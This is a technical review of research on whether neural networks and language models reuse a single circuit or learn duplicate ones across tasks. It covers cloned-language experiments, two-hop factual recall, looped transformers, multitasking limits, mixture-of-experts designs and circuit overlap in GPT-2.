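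In a companion test, networks had to add or multiply the same two numbers, depending on an extra input. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. When the researchers kept only the addition weights of a non-recurrent network and set the extra input to multiplication, the network tended to add. Sharing therefore depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the computations were. This fits the earlier result that separate inputs and outputs remove the saving in a linear network.

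Spare capacity also affected whether networks reused weights. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Only the first layer had to change between tasks, because it could undo the shuffling and pass a normal image to the rest. After each task, the researchers froze the weights that task used and left the others free. The network used free weights for new tasks as long as there were enough, and reused frozen ones only when a layer filled up. When the switches that selected weights started in a position that favoured old ones, the later layers shared much more, so the old weights had been usable all along.

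The addition tests do not show whether gradient descent could have reached a single adder from any starting point. Nobody built a network with a single adder, and learning to send two pairs of numbers to one adder may be hard. Cloned languages allow a stricter test, because researchers can construct the shared solution and check that it works.

### Languages that differ only in their tokens

BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and a version trained on about a hundred languages transfers skills between them surprisingly well. To test whether this depends on shared words, Karthikeyan K and colleagues introduced "Fake-English" in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019). They made it by replacing every character of English with a different symbol, so it keeps the grammar, meanings and word frequencies of English but shares no vocabulary with it. BERT still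 transferred very well from Fake-English to English.

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, made the copy after cutting the text into tokens, as later studies do. With an original vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, token 195 in English becomes token 2,243 in the copy. A token and its copy start with unrelated random embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them when they enter the network.

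Dufter and Schütze trained small BERT models on an easy-to-read New Testament and its copy. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how often a word or sentence in one copy had activations closest to those of its counterpart in the other. The standard model scored 0.70, so it had largely matched the two copies. But the copies shared embeddings for positions in the sentence and special tokens, such as the one that marks a hidden word. BERT's training also replaces some words with random ones, which put tokens from each copy into sentences of the other. Without these three links, the score fell to 0.12. Making the model much larger as well reduced the score to 0.00, although the model still fitted its training text.

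Dufter and Schütze suggest that a small model aligns the copies because it has too few parameters to model each one separately. Alignment also depended on the text. Giving each copy a different half of the text lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.25, and reversing the word order in one copy lowered it to 0.01. These results are averages over five runs, and few later studies use as many. But the score measures how similar the activations are, which is weaker evidence of a shared circuit than transfer of learning.

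### An even split and an uneven one

In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024), Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues measured transfer in models that predict the next token, as current language models do. They trained a model with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 1.2 billion tokens of English books, and randomly assigned each passage to one of two copies of English. They report perplexity, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

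With a single language, the model reached a perplexity of 21.9 on the full data and 25.3 on half of it. With the data split evenly between two copies of the language, perplexity should be close to 21.9 if the model learned them as one language, and about 25.3 if it learned them separately without interference. The result was 26.1, slightly worse than training on half the data without the second copy.

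The outcome changed when one copy made up 90% of the data. The mixed model's perplexity on the rarer copy was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on the same amount of that copy alone. Schäfer and colleagues express the gain as token efficiency, which is the number of tokens a one-language model would need to do equally well, divided by the number of tokens in that language that the mixed model saw. Token efficiency was 2.08 for the rarer copy, versus 0.89 for each copy in the even split. It was 1.00 for the main copy, meaning that mixing neither helped nor hurt performance on it.

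Measurements inside the models are consistent with this. Schäfer and colleagues gave a trained model the same sentence in each copy and computed the weight changes that each version would produce. The average similarity of those changes was 0.07 after training on an even split and 0.53 after a 90/10 split. This helps to explain why the reinforcement argument fails for the even split. Pope's shared circuit and Saxe's shared pathway both win because several tasks push the same weights in the same direction, but after the even split the two copies pushed them in nearly unrelated directions. The larger gain for the rarer copy fits Pope's argument, which predicts this when one task has much less data than the other.

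More training widened the difference. With three times the data, the token efficiency of the even split fell from 0.89 to 0.64. With four times the data, the 90/10 model outperformed the even-split model on both copies, even though it had seen far less of the rarer one. This is evidence against the idea that two established circuits only need more training to merge.

The imbalance doesn't have to last. Schäfer and colleagues trained a model on a 90/10 mix for the first half of training and a 10/90 mix for the second, so it saw both copies equally overall. With three times the data, it reached perplexities of 21.5 and 19.3, compared with 22.2 for both copies under a constant even split. Training mostly on one copy first seems to give the other something to connect to, as the earlier argument about greedy learning suggested. But the first copy has to remain in the training data. A model that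 switched completely from one copy to the other forgot the first and reached a perplexity of only 31.4 on the second, worse than if it had never seen the first, though a falling learning rate may explain part of this.

The effect was weaker for English and French. With a 90/10 split and separate vocabularies, French had a token efficiency of 1.05. Merging the tokens the two languages share raised it to 1.27, but the advantage disappeared with longer training. The uneven split also did not clearly make the two languages' activations more similar.

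### The same duplicates in mixed company

A related experiment shows that separate tokens alone do not force a model to learn everything twice. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, also duplicated every token, but chose between the two versions at random for each word instead of once for each passage. The model needed about 17% more data than one without duplicates. Its perplexity was 22.7, compared with 21.9 for a model with single tokens and 25.3 for one trained on half the data. The two versions of a token had an average embedding similarity of about 0.8. After fine-tuning on one set of tokens, the model did equally well on the other.

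The two experiments use the same vocabulary and the same English text but differ in which tokens appear together. When a coin toss picks the version of each word, both versions of "cat" appear after both versions of "the", so training pushes the two "cat" embeddings in the same direction. In a cloned language, each version appears only with tokens from its own copy, so what the network learns about one version of "cat" depends on embeddings unrelated to those in the other copy.

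### More copies

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested up to eight copies in models with 1.1 million to about a billion parameters. They use "compartmentalization" to mean treating several presentations of the same thing as partly or entirely separate. To rule out too little training as the explanation, they trained each model for a million steps on about 131 billion tokens of web text, far more than is usual for models of this size.

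The main measure is slowdown, the number of steps a model with several copies needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number a model with one copy needs. Slowdown grew with the number of copies. In a model with 41.9 million parameters, it was 5.0 with eight copies at a loss of 4.5. Having more copies also raised the final loss. In a model with 14.7 million parameters, two copies added 0.154 and four added 0.310. Because the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, an increase of 0.154 raises perplexity by about 17%. Two copies still added about 0.15 in the largest model, which had almost 70 times as many parameters.

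Howe and Wingate also varied the second half of the data. Random tokens did not slow the learning of English, but Russian and a second copy of English did. The model apparently used capacity on any data with structure, even when it was already learning the same structure in other tokens.

They then found two ways to match the performance of a model trained on a single language. In the first, matching tokens start with identical embeddings, which training can then change freely, and the model learns as fast as one with a single language. The second takes a model that has finished training on one language, duplicates its embeddings and output weights, and trains it for another 20,000 steps. This model also matches the single-language result, with two, four or eight copies. The shared solution therefore fits in the network, and gradient descent stays close to it when it starts nearby, but did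 not find it in a million steps from random embeddings.

### Converting slowdown into token efficiency

Schäfer and colleagues' ten-copy result is compatible with Howe and Wingate's report that more copies hurt, because the two measures compare the model with different baselines. When Schäfer and colleagues divided the data equally among ten copies, token efficiency rose to about 1.7, so more copies appeared to help.

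Suppose a model trains on *N* tokens, of which a share *p* is in one copy, and does as well in that copy as a one-language model trained on *N*/*s* tokens. Its slowdown is *s*, and its token efficiency is

(*N*/*s*)/(*pN*) = 1/(*ps*).

With *c* equal copies, *p* is 1/*c* and token efficiency is *c*/*s*. Howe and Wingate's fivefold slowdown with eight copies therefore gives a token efficiency of 8/5 = 1.6, almost the same as for ten copies. With eight copies, token efficiency would range from 1 for separate learning without interference (a slowdown of 8) to 8 for complete sharing (a slowdown of 1).

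The same numbers determine the value *v* of a token in another copy relative to a token in the copy itself. The model has learned from the equivalent of *pN* + *v*(1 − *p*)*N* tokens. Setting this equal to *N*/*s* gives *v* = (1/*s* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

| Copies | Slowdown | Token efficiency (with complete sharing) | Value of a token in another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, even split | 2.2 | 0.89 (2) | −11% |
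| Two, 90/10 split, rarer copy | 4.8 | 2.08 (10) | 12% |
| Eight, even split | 5.0 | 1.6 (8) | 9% |
| Ten, even split | 6.0 | 1.68 (10) | 8% |
| Ten, one with half the data, a rarer copy | 5.1 | 3.56 (18) | 15% |

The row for eight copies uses Howe and Wingate's result, and the other rows use results from Schäfer and colleagues. The values are net figures because copies also compete for capacity. The negative value for two copies means that competition outweighed any sharing. Slowdown also depends on the loss at which it is measured. The models with many copies still clearly shared something, since a token in another copy would otherwise be worth nothing. But such a token was worth far less than the 100% that complete sharing would give. The high token efficiency of rare copies also partly reflects how little of the data they make up.

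### Attempts to make the copies merge

Weight decay alone made almost no difference. Howe and Wingate tried five strengths, from 0 to 0.2, with two to eight copies, and the final loss varied by less than 0.03. Training was long enough for weight decay to have an effect. Their training method shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength, so at the highest strength, a weight that nothing else affected would have shrunk to about 2% of its original size by the end of training.

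This result is stronger evidence against merging than the experiment with separate sums. In that experiment, sharing might have needed a lot of extra machinery to translate. In a cloned language, the embeddings of the second copy can do the translating, and the model needs them anyway. The shared design therefore needs little beyond a signal for which copy to write in, and it should be smaller than the separate one. Training still didn't find it, which suggests that the shared solution is hard to reach, rather than that training is biased toward the separate one.

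Howe and Wingate next added translations, each consisting of a text in one copy followed by the same text in another. The models learned to translate almost perfectly within about 60,000 steps, but with most numbers of copies they got no better at ordinary text, and sometimes got slightly worse. A model can translate by looking up the counterpart of each token in the first half, which requires a dictionary but no shared grammar or knowledge.

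With eight copies, translations helped once they made up enough of the data. In the largest model, raising the share of translations from a quarter to a half reduced the extra loss from 0.35–0.44 to 0.19–0.24. Weight decay strengthened this effect in the 14.7-million-parameter model. With translations at 75% of the data and strong weight decay, the improvement also appeared with six copies, but never with five. The best result with eight copies was a loss of 4.035, which was lower than any loss with two copies in these experiments and about 0.10 above the single-language result. Weight decay may therefore help a network use a link between copies once the data contain one.

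Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, found something similar with real languages. They trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish, with translated sentences making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data. In the middle layers, the activations for the two languages ended up about equally similar in all four models. Translations slightly reduced the number of language-specific neurons and may have sped up alignment early in training. These shares of translated data are far below those that helped Howe and Wingate's models. However, even the model without translations developed partly shared representations, which is more sharing than in most cloned languages. The high proportion of English in the data (80%) or the vocabulary common to both languages, such as names,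 could have helped.

Howe and Wingate's strongest intervention changed the training objective. It rewarded the model for making a text's middle-layer activations in two copies similar to each other and different from those of 31 other texts. This removed 84% of the extra loss with eight copies, 83% with six and 26% with four, but none with two. With two copies, increasing the number of texts in each comparison from 32 to 512 did remove about 43% of the extra loss. The thresholds at six and eight copies may therefore depend on the details of the method, and Howe and Wingate do not have an explanation for them.

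The experiments have other limits. Nearly all the results come from single runs. The models process only 64 tokens at a time, which leaves little room for the long-range structure that copies could share. The learning rate was low and constant, which might have kept the models close to their starting point.

### Chinese and invented biographies

Howe and Wingate then used separate tokens as a baseline for data in which the amount of sharing is unknown. They trained models with 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia, once with an ordinary vocabulary and once with an entirely separate vocabulary for each language. The English loss was nearly the same both ways, and higher than for a model trained on English alone. They conclude that small models learn the two languages almost separately early in training.

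The comparison can't establish this on its own. English and Chinese use different scripts, so they have few tokens in common even in an ordinary vocabulary, and separating those few changes little. The two curves should therefore be close whether the model shares a lot between the languages or nothing. The loss was higher than with English alone, which is better evidence, but these models also had little training, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about larger ones.

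The second case study used one language and two formats. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and presented the same facts about them as biographies and as questions with answers. They trained models with 35 million parameters, too small to memorise everything easily, and tested whether the models could complete the biographies correctly. These results are averages over three runs:

| Training data | Facts recalled in biographies |
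|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Biographies and questions, with separate tokens | 51.5% |
| Biographies and questions, with the same tokens | 18.8% |

Adding questions reduced recall of the biographies by 39% with separate tokens and by 78% with the same tokens. Recall should have fallen only slightly if the models had stored each fact once and used it in both formats. The models answered nearly all the questions correctly in both cases, so the questions seem to have taken capacity from the biographies.

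Shared tokens therefore do not guarantee a shared store of facts, and they can make interference worse. This is closer to the entanglement that Kumar and colleagues describe than to clean duplication. However, the model with separate tokens also had the advantage of extra parameters from its second set of embeddings.

### A larger test with invented facts

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), Gaber, Dolev and colleagues tested cloned English in models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters. They used passages of 2,048 tokens and a more typical learning rate, so neither short texts nor unusually slow learning can explain their results.

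They mixed 2,048 invented facts into the training text, such as that a made-up company sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each copy, in many different wordings. They then asked multiple-choice questions about the facts and fitted the equation

accuracy in copy A = *α* + *β*_A*N*_A + *β*_B*N*_B,

where *N*_A and *N*_B are the number of times a fact appeared in each copy. The ratio *β*_B/*β*_A is the value of reading a fact in the other copy, as a percentage of the value of reading it in the same copy. They averaged the ratio over both directions.

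The value was −2.6% in the smaller model and −1.5% in the larger one. Gaber and colleagues treat small negative values as noise, so reading a fact in one copy did not help the other. Both models used weight decay at a strength of 0.1. The smaller model's training run was short enough that decay could have shrunk an otherwise unaffected weight by at most about a fifth, while in the larger model it could have shrunk such a weight by more than half.

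Gaber and colleagues then gave the copies various things in common, in the smaller model:

| What the two copies had in common | Value of a fact read in the other copy |
|---|---|
| The same training text, apart from the invented facts | −0.1% |
| The same tokens, but with different meanings | −2.6% |
| 20% of each embedding | 8.6% |
| 50% of each embedding | 82.7% |
| Identical embeddings at the start of training only | 78.6% |
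| The 0.5% most frequent tokens | 43.1% |
| The 2% most frequent tokens | 59.9% |
| Words swapped between copies in 60% of documents | 71.8% |

Sharing a few tokens can have a large effect if they are frequent enough. The most frequent 2% of the vocabulary makes up half of all running text. When Gaber and colleagues shared 8% of the vocabulary, the value was 66.9% for a set that covered 69% of the text, but 51.7% for a less frequent set that covered 47%. Swapping words between copies works much like the coin toss at each word, because it puts tokens from both copies in the same contexts.

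Howe and Wingate found that identical starting embeddings remove the whole penalty, but this result qualifies their finding. Identical embeddings start the model close to the shared solution, and training then moves matching tokens apart. By the end, the tokens' average similarity was 0.94, and about a fifth of each fact's value was lost. The loss was larger for a second set of facts, about people with common names, where the value was only 59.4%. Howe and Wingate measured average prediction, which depends mostly on frequent words, so a drift that hardly affects those words could still prevent a fact about a rare name from transferring.

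The embeddings also give the most direct evidence that the model learned the same thing twice. Without any link between the copies, matching tokens had a similarity of only 0.012 after training, where 0 is chance. But a single linear transformation, fitted on 80% of the tokens, raised the similarity of the remaining pairs to 0.56. The two sets of embeddings therefore had much the same internal arrangement, in different orientations. The model had learned how English words relate to one another separately for each copy.

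A failure to transfer facts does not show that every circuit has a duplicate, because a model could use a single lookup circuit for both copies and still have to store "this company sells bicycles" twice, under two unrelated names. The need to store facts separately may explain why eight or ten copies can improve general prediction while an invented fact stays in the copy where the model read it, although nobody has yet tested facts with that many copies. Each of Gaber and colleagues' results comes from a single training run. Most of the differences in the table are too large and regular for chance to be a likely explanation, but differences of a few points mean little.

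### What brought copies together

Nearly all the strong sharing in these experiments followed from a link between the two sets of inputs. Some links were part of the vocabulary, such as frequent tokens that both copies used or partly identical embeddings. Others came from the data, when tokens from both copies appeared in the same contexts. The link had to connect tokens with the same meaning, since shared tokens with different meanings gave no transfer. Without such a link, sharing was partial at best, and it appeared when one copy dominated or there were many copies. Identical text, a larger model, longer training and weight decay did not produce sharing by themselves.

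This evidence supports the first premise of the argument for merging, that one general circuit can do the work of several. It supports the second, that training favours the general circuit, only where the tasks already push the weights in similar directions. The third premise, that training can get from narrow circuits to the general one, has the least support. Models with two copies did not close the gap in a million training steps, even though a shared solution was available and would have lowered the loss. No study has yet removed the circuits for one cloned language and tested the other, as Csordás and colleagues did with sums, so we still don't know how much of the network the copies duplicate.

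Cloned languages are close to a worst case for reuse. Digits and number words, by contrast, appear in the same sentences, surrounded by the same tokens, so they have the kind of link that helped most. But a link that works for perfect copies can fail for real languages. When Gaber and colleagues swapped words between English and Arabic in up to 60% of documents, the value of a fact read in the other language never rose above 2.2%.

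## When one circuit cannot serve two tasks

With cloned languages, a shared solution fitted in the network, but training failed to find it. In other cases the architecture rules out a shared solution, so the network needs a second copy however strongly training favours reuse. For example, a standard transformer needs a second copy of its lookup circuit when it has to feed the result of one lookup into another of the same kind.

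### Layer order and two-step questions

To complete "The birthplace of the author of *Emma* is", a model has to identify the author, Jane Austen, and then find where she was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Austen the bridge entity. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, and each layer reads only the output of earlier layers. If the model identifies the author in layer 10 but stores birthplaces in layer 5, layer 5 runs too early to use the author's name. Later tokens in the prompt don't help, because layer 5 can't read layer 10's output at any token. To look up Austen's birthplace, the model needs birthplaces stored somewhere after layer 10.

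If the model needed birthplaces only at the second step, one copy in the late layers could be enough, since those layers could also answer the direct question of where Austen was born. But when the same facts can be needed at either step, as in "Bob's boss's boss", the model must store them twice or memorise the answer to every two-step question.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, calculate how much storage a network needs to answer two-step questions, such as who Bob's boss's boss is. Let *f* be a lookup that takes a person and a relation and returns another person. A network that could run *f* twice would compute *f*(*f*(Bob, boss), boss) and need only one copy of the facts, which takes *NR* log₂ *N* bits for *N* people and *R* relations. A transformer has to compute *f*₂(*f*₁(Bob, boss), boss), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ hold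 the same facts in different layers, so it needs twice as many bits. A table of all two-step answers would take *NR*² log₂ *N* bits. For 1,000 people and 17 relations, the three totals are about 170,000, 340,000 and 2.9 million bits.

The two arrangements also differ in which new questions they let a model answer. A model with a single lookup can use any fact it has learned in either step, while a model with two lookups needs training that used the first fact as a first step and the second fact as a second step. Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers on every fact as a one-step question, and on two-step questions that left out particular people, relations or facts in one position. The models answered new two-step questions only if training had used each half in the same position, as we would expect if they had two copies of the lookup.

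The amount of information the models stored also suggested two copies, though less clearly. Earlier work had found that transformers memorise up to about two bits per parameter. The calculation that assumed two copies fitted this limit best, although models trained only on one-step questions reached just 1.6 bits. Johnston and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations. The probes recovered the bridge entity no better from models that seemed to combine facts than from models that had memorised the answers.

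### Facts that a transformer stores twice

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, were more successful at locating the two lookups. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, for a total of 40,000 facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-step combinations of 38,000 of the facts. They left the other 2,000 facts out of the combinations.

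The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it could answer at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the 38,000 facts. After about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them, which is another case of grokking. But after two million steps it had still not learned to combine the 2,000 held-out facts with one another.

Wang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts and found that the first five layers look up the bridge entity and the last three look up the answer. The first lookup also worked for the held-out facts. They conclude that the upper layers contain a second copy of only the facts that had appeared as second steps in training.

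With two copies, the model had to store at most 80,000 facts, compared with 313,600 if it memorised everything. Stronger weight decay made the model generalise sooner. Because no general solution was possible in this architecture without duplicates, weight decay favoured a solution that had them.

A comparison task served as a control. The model had to compare an attribute of two entities, such as their ages, which also requires two facts. It could look up both facts at once, each at its own entity's token, so it needed only one copy of the facts in the lower layers. After grokking, the model could also compare facts that had not appeared in any comparison during training.

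Later experiments support the idea that the second copy has to be learned in place. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, a 2025 study of the same kind of task, removed chosen facts from the second step of all training questions. The model then failed on questions that needed those facts in the second step, although it had seen them in other roles. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models correctly answered up to 71% of two-step questions about people whose facts they had seen combined in pretraining, but only 1–2% of those about other people.

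Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, explain why training a model on a fact by itself doesn't store the fact in the upper layers. For a one-step question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output, so training puts little pressure on the upper layers to store the fact. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the held-out facts, presented as internal activations instead of tokens. The model became much better at using those facts as second steps.

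### Two-step questions in large models

Large language models show signs of the same limit. According to *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), these models retrieve a fact from shallow MLP blocks when a prompt asks for it directly, and from deeper ones when the fact is a hidden step in a longer question. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which often corrected the model's wrong answers to two-step questions.

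*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) varied the layer at which the bridge entity became available. In two Qwen models, supplying it in the early to middle layers raised accuracy on the second step from 3–6% to 20–26%, while supplying it in late layers did not help. If the last layers had held a complete, usable copy of the facts, supplying the entity late would have helped too.

But having the facts in the right layers is not enough. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained first-step facts into layers 0–12 of a model and second-step facts into layers 12–24, and the model still failed to combine them. The later layers may have stored the second-step facts in a form that kept the model from retrieving them with a bridge entity, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

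Large models may not always take the steps in order, either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes a process in which partial recall of one step makes recall of another more likely. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that, for most of the facts it examined, more than one set of layers was sufficient to retrieve the fact. Some of these sets of layers could serve as the second copy, though they could also be backups for the same question.

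Some models now answer many two-step questions without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro, an older Google model, answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. These scores are compatible with duplicate circuits, because ordinary text uses well-known facts in many roles.

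### Running the same layers again

A model can avoid the problem by writing out the bridge entity. Once "Jane Austen" is in the text, it enters at the first layer, so the early lookup can process it. One copy of the facts is then enough for any number of steps.

When Johnston and colleagues let models write out the bridge, the amount the models stored was consistent with one copy of each fact. These models could always use a fact as a second step, even if it had never appeared there in training. They were less reliable when training left out other parts of the questions, and they always failed on two-step questions that started with a person who had never been the starting point of one in training.

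A looped transformer can reuse a lookup without writing anything out, because it applies the same stack of layers several times, passing each round's output into the next. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested a four-layer stack on data of the same size as Wang and colleagues'. The stack never combined held-out facts when it was run once, and neither did an ordinary eight-layer transformer. It learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes through the data when it was run twice, and after about 2,000 when it was run four times.

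Zhang and colleagues also tested a looped model, which answered 97% of questions correctly when only the second fact was held out and 84% when both were. On questions in natural language, the scores were 79% and 66%. Looping made the bridge entity's activations resemble those of an ordinary input. In layer 5, they had a similarity of 0.81 to the same entity's activations in layer 1, compared with about 0 in the standard model.

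Longer chains give stronger evidence that the rounds reuse one circuit. In another experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained a looped model on chains of gradually increasing length. It needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four facts, but few more to reach 19 facts. By contrast, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of layers an ordinary transformer needs grows linearly with the length of the chain, and the amount of training data it needs grows exponentially.

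Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, intervened in one of Kohli and colleagues' models. When they replaced a bridge entity partway through a chain with a different one, the later entities and the final answer changed accordingly. When they substituted the same entity from a question that had reached it by a different relation, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases. The later rounds seem to depend on the entity itself, regardless of how the model reached it, as expected of a general lookup.

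Shared weights allow a network to reuse a circuit but don't guarantee that it will. The recurrent network given two identical sums in sequence could also have run one adder twice, but it learned two adders. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that a plain looped transformer remained far from perfect on two-step questions, especially those with held-out facts.

The training objective also matters. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a looped transformer to predict every token, as language models do, instead of only the answer. It answered almost no two-step questions whose bridge entity had not appeared in a two-step question during training. They then designed three versions that pass the bridge entity to the second round as a token embedding. Two of them answered these questions almost perfectly when trained only on answers. With training on every token,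 accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model could still recall both facts.

### Two inputs at the same moment

A circuit also cannot process two different inputs in the same place at the same time. Suppose a circuit doubles its input. If 3 and 5 arrive together, their signals add up to 8 and the circuit returns 16, and no later layer can recover 6 and 10 from that. To double both numbers at once, the network needs a second circuit or a second place to run the same circuit.

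A transformer can often run one circuit on two inputs at once, because it applies the same weights separately at every token. Wang and colleagues' comparison model could look up two facts this way with a single copy of the lookup circuit. One copy is not enough when both inputs have to pass through the circuit at the same token and layer.

Sharing can cause interference even when two tasks have different inputs and outputs. For example, suppose a network has learned to read a word aloud and to press a button for the colour it is printed in, and can do both at once. It then learns to name the colour aloud, using the same internal representation of colour as the button task. When it next sees "red" printed in blue and tries to do the first two tasks together, the colour representation is active for the button and the speech output is active for the word. The new connection therefore sends "blue"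 to the speech output, which should produce "red". A separate representation of colour for naming, switched off when not in use, would prevent this.

In *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020), Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues compare the two designs. A network with *N* kinds of input and *K* kinds of output needs *N* sets of hidden representations in the shared design and *NK* in the separate design, or 10 and 100 when there are ten of each. If it has learned all 100 tasks, it can perform only one at a time without interference in the shared design, but up to ten in the separate design.

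Sharing still speeds up learning, as Musslick and colleagues found in 2017. It does so for the same reason that shared pathways win Saxe and colleagues' race. Training can therefore favour a shared circuit that later prevents the network from doing two tasks at once, unless the training includes doing them at once.

In *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2016) generalise the example. They draw a graph with inputs on one side, outputs on the other, and a line from input to output for each task the network has learned. Two tasks can run at the same time if they share no input or output and no third line connects the input of one to the output of the other. In the example, the third line is the task of naming the colour aloud.

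Suppose there are *n* inputs and *n* outputs, and each takes part in *d* tasks. Alon and colleagues prove that, however the inputs and outputs are connected, there is a set of *n* tasks, no two of which share an input or output, where at most 9*n*/√*d* can run together. This is 30% of the set if *d* is 900 and 15% if *d* is 3,600. The limit applies to the worst set of tasks, and even some densely connected networks can run *n*/2 well-chosen tasks at once.

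The argument also treats interference as all or nothing, but a real network may tolerate some. Still, *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) found that a similar calculation predicted how many tasks trained networks could perform at once.

### One task at a time

Recurrent networks that perform one task at a time face neither limit. They apply the same weights at every time step, so a circuit can process its own earlier output, and they never have to keep two tasks apart. If these limits were the main obstacle to reuse, such networks should share more circuits between tasks.

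In 2019, Yang and colleagues introduced a widely used set of cognitive tasks for testing when networks reuse a circuit across tasks. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* describes their network, which has 256 recurrent units. Its inputs are two rings of 32 units, one for each stimulus, and a signal that indicates when to hold still.

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) found that networks trained on many tasks reuse dynamical motifs, patterns of change in activity that carry out part of a task. The version of the task set in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* has 15 tasks, and a separate input specifies which one the network should perform.

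*Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* describes two memory tasks that can share part of a circuit. In one, the network receives an angle, waits after it disappears, and then reports it. In the other, it reports the opposite angle. Both tasks require holding an angle in memory and differ only in the response, so the network can use one motif for the waiting period and let the task signal select the response.

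Sharing a motif is closer to reuse in the strict sense than just sharing units, because the motif describes what the units do over time. The tasks also use the same inputs and outputs, so the network doesn't need the translators that make sharing less efficient elsewhere. Similar sharing may occur in brains. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* reports it in two monkeys that switched between three related tasks.

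### Experts that relearn the same things

Some language models also make it harder to share a circuit because they send different tokens through different weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a single MLP block with many blocks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. This lets the model have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. But if the router sends "7" to one expert and "seven" to another, neither token can use a circuit in the other's expert.

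*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) argues that several experts may therefore learn the same common knowledge. If each of 64 experts used a tenth of its weights for it, the layer would use 6.4 experts' worth of weights to store what could fit in a tenth of one expert. To avoid this, DeepSeekMoE sends every token through a few shared experts as well as the ones the router selects, an idea the paper credits to earlier work by Rajbhandari and colleagues. The shared experts can hold common knowledge, leaving the others free to specialise. The router selects fewer of the other experts to keep the amount of computation constant.

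A shared expert also learns from every token. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) proves, for a simplified statistical model, that shared experts need less data than routed ones to reach the same accuracy. However, nothing in the design prevents a routed expert from keeping its own copy of what the shared expert has learned.

Developers have since made different choices about whether to use shared experts. According to their technical reports, DeepSeek-V3 (2024) sends each token through one shared expert and eight of 256 routed experts, while Qwen3 (2025) dropped the shared experts that an earlier Qwen model had used. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, still presents shared experts as a way to reduce redundancy. A model without them can also avoid some duplication, because all tokens use the same attention heads and the router can learn to send "7" and "seven" to the same expert.

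## What overlapping circuits in language models show

In the experiments on cloned languages and two-step questions, researchers designed the tasks and knew what a shared circuit would have to do. With an ordinary language model, they have to infer reuse or duplication from how much two tasks' circuits overlap, but overlap can be high without reuse and low without duplication.

### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

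*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, is the best-known comparison and covers two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to continue a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". In Colored Objects, the model reads a list of three objects with their colours and has to name the colour of one.

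Researchers had already worked out how a smaller GPT-2 solves IOI, and Merullo and colleagues found the same steps in the larger model. Some attention heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then steer later heads' attention away from "Tom", and mover heads copy the remaining name into the answer. In Colored Objects, many of the same heads detect that the object in the question also appeared in the list. Content gatherer heads then pass on which object it is, and mover heads copy its colour.

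The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads and share 25 of them, an overlap of 78%. Only the IOI circuit includes the three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The three content gatherers appear only in the Colored Objects circuit. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much, since the IOI circuit in the smaller GPT-2 shares almost no heads with a known circuit for judging which number is greater.

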